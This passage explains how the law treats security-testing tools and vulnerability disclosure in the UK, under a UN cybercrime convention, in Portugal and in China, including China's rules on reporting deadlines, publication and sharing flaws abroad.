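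National laws can go further. In the United Kingdom, supplying a tool is an offence if the supplier believes that someone is likely to use it for computer crime, even if the supplier doesn't want them to. A developer there should describe likely misuse carefully in a release statement, and include the tool's legitimate purpose and the precautions taken.

A United Nations convention on cybercrime, opened for signature in October 2025, contains a similar article that also exempts authorized testing. The convention takes effect 90 days after the 40th country ratifies it. Portugal changed its law in December 2025 to protect researchers who look for flaws in good faith and report them promptly. That protection covers access to systems but doesn't settle whether a researcher may publish an exploit.

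China's rules are stricter about publication. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. Researchers may not publish a flaw before the company offers a fix, unless they have agreed with the company that earlier publication is necessary and have told the authorities. Researchers who publish details must release a fix or protective advice at the same time.

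The rules also forbid publishing programs made specifically to exploit flaws for harmful purposes. Unlike Article 6, they don't expressly exempt tools used in authorized testing, so a developer of such a tool has to rely on the ban being limited to harmful purposes. Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised the fines for many violations.

International teams may have the most trouble with China's ban on giving undisclosed flaws to foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's maker. Using a tool to reproduce published flaws would not normally break the ban. But such tools sometimes find a new flaw by accident, and a researcher in China could then break the rules just by sending the log to a co-author abroad.
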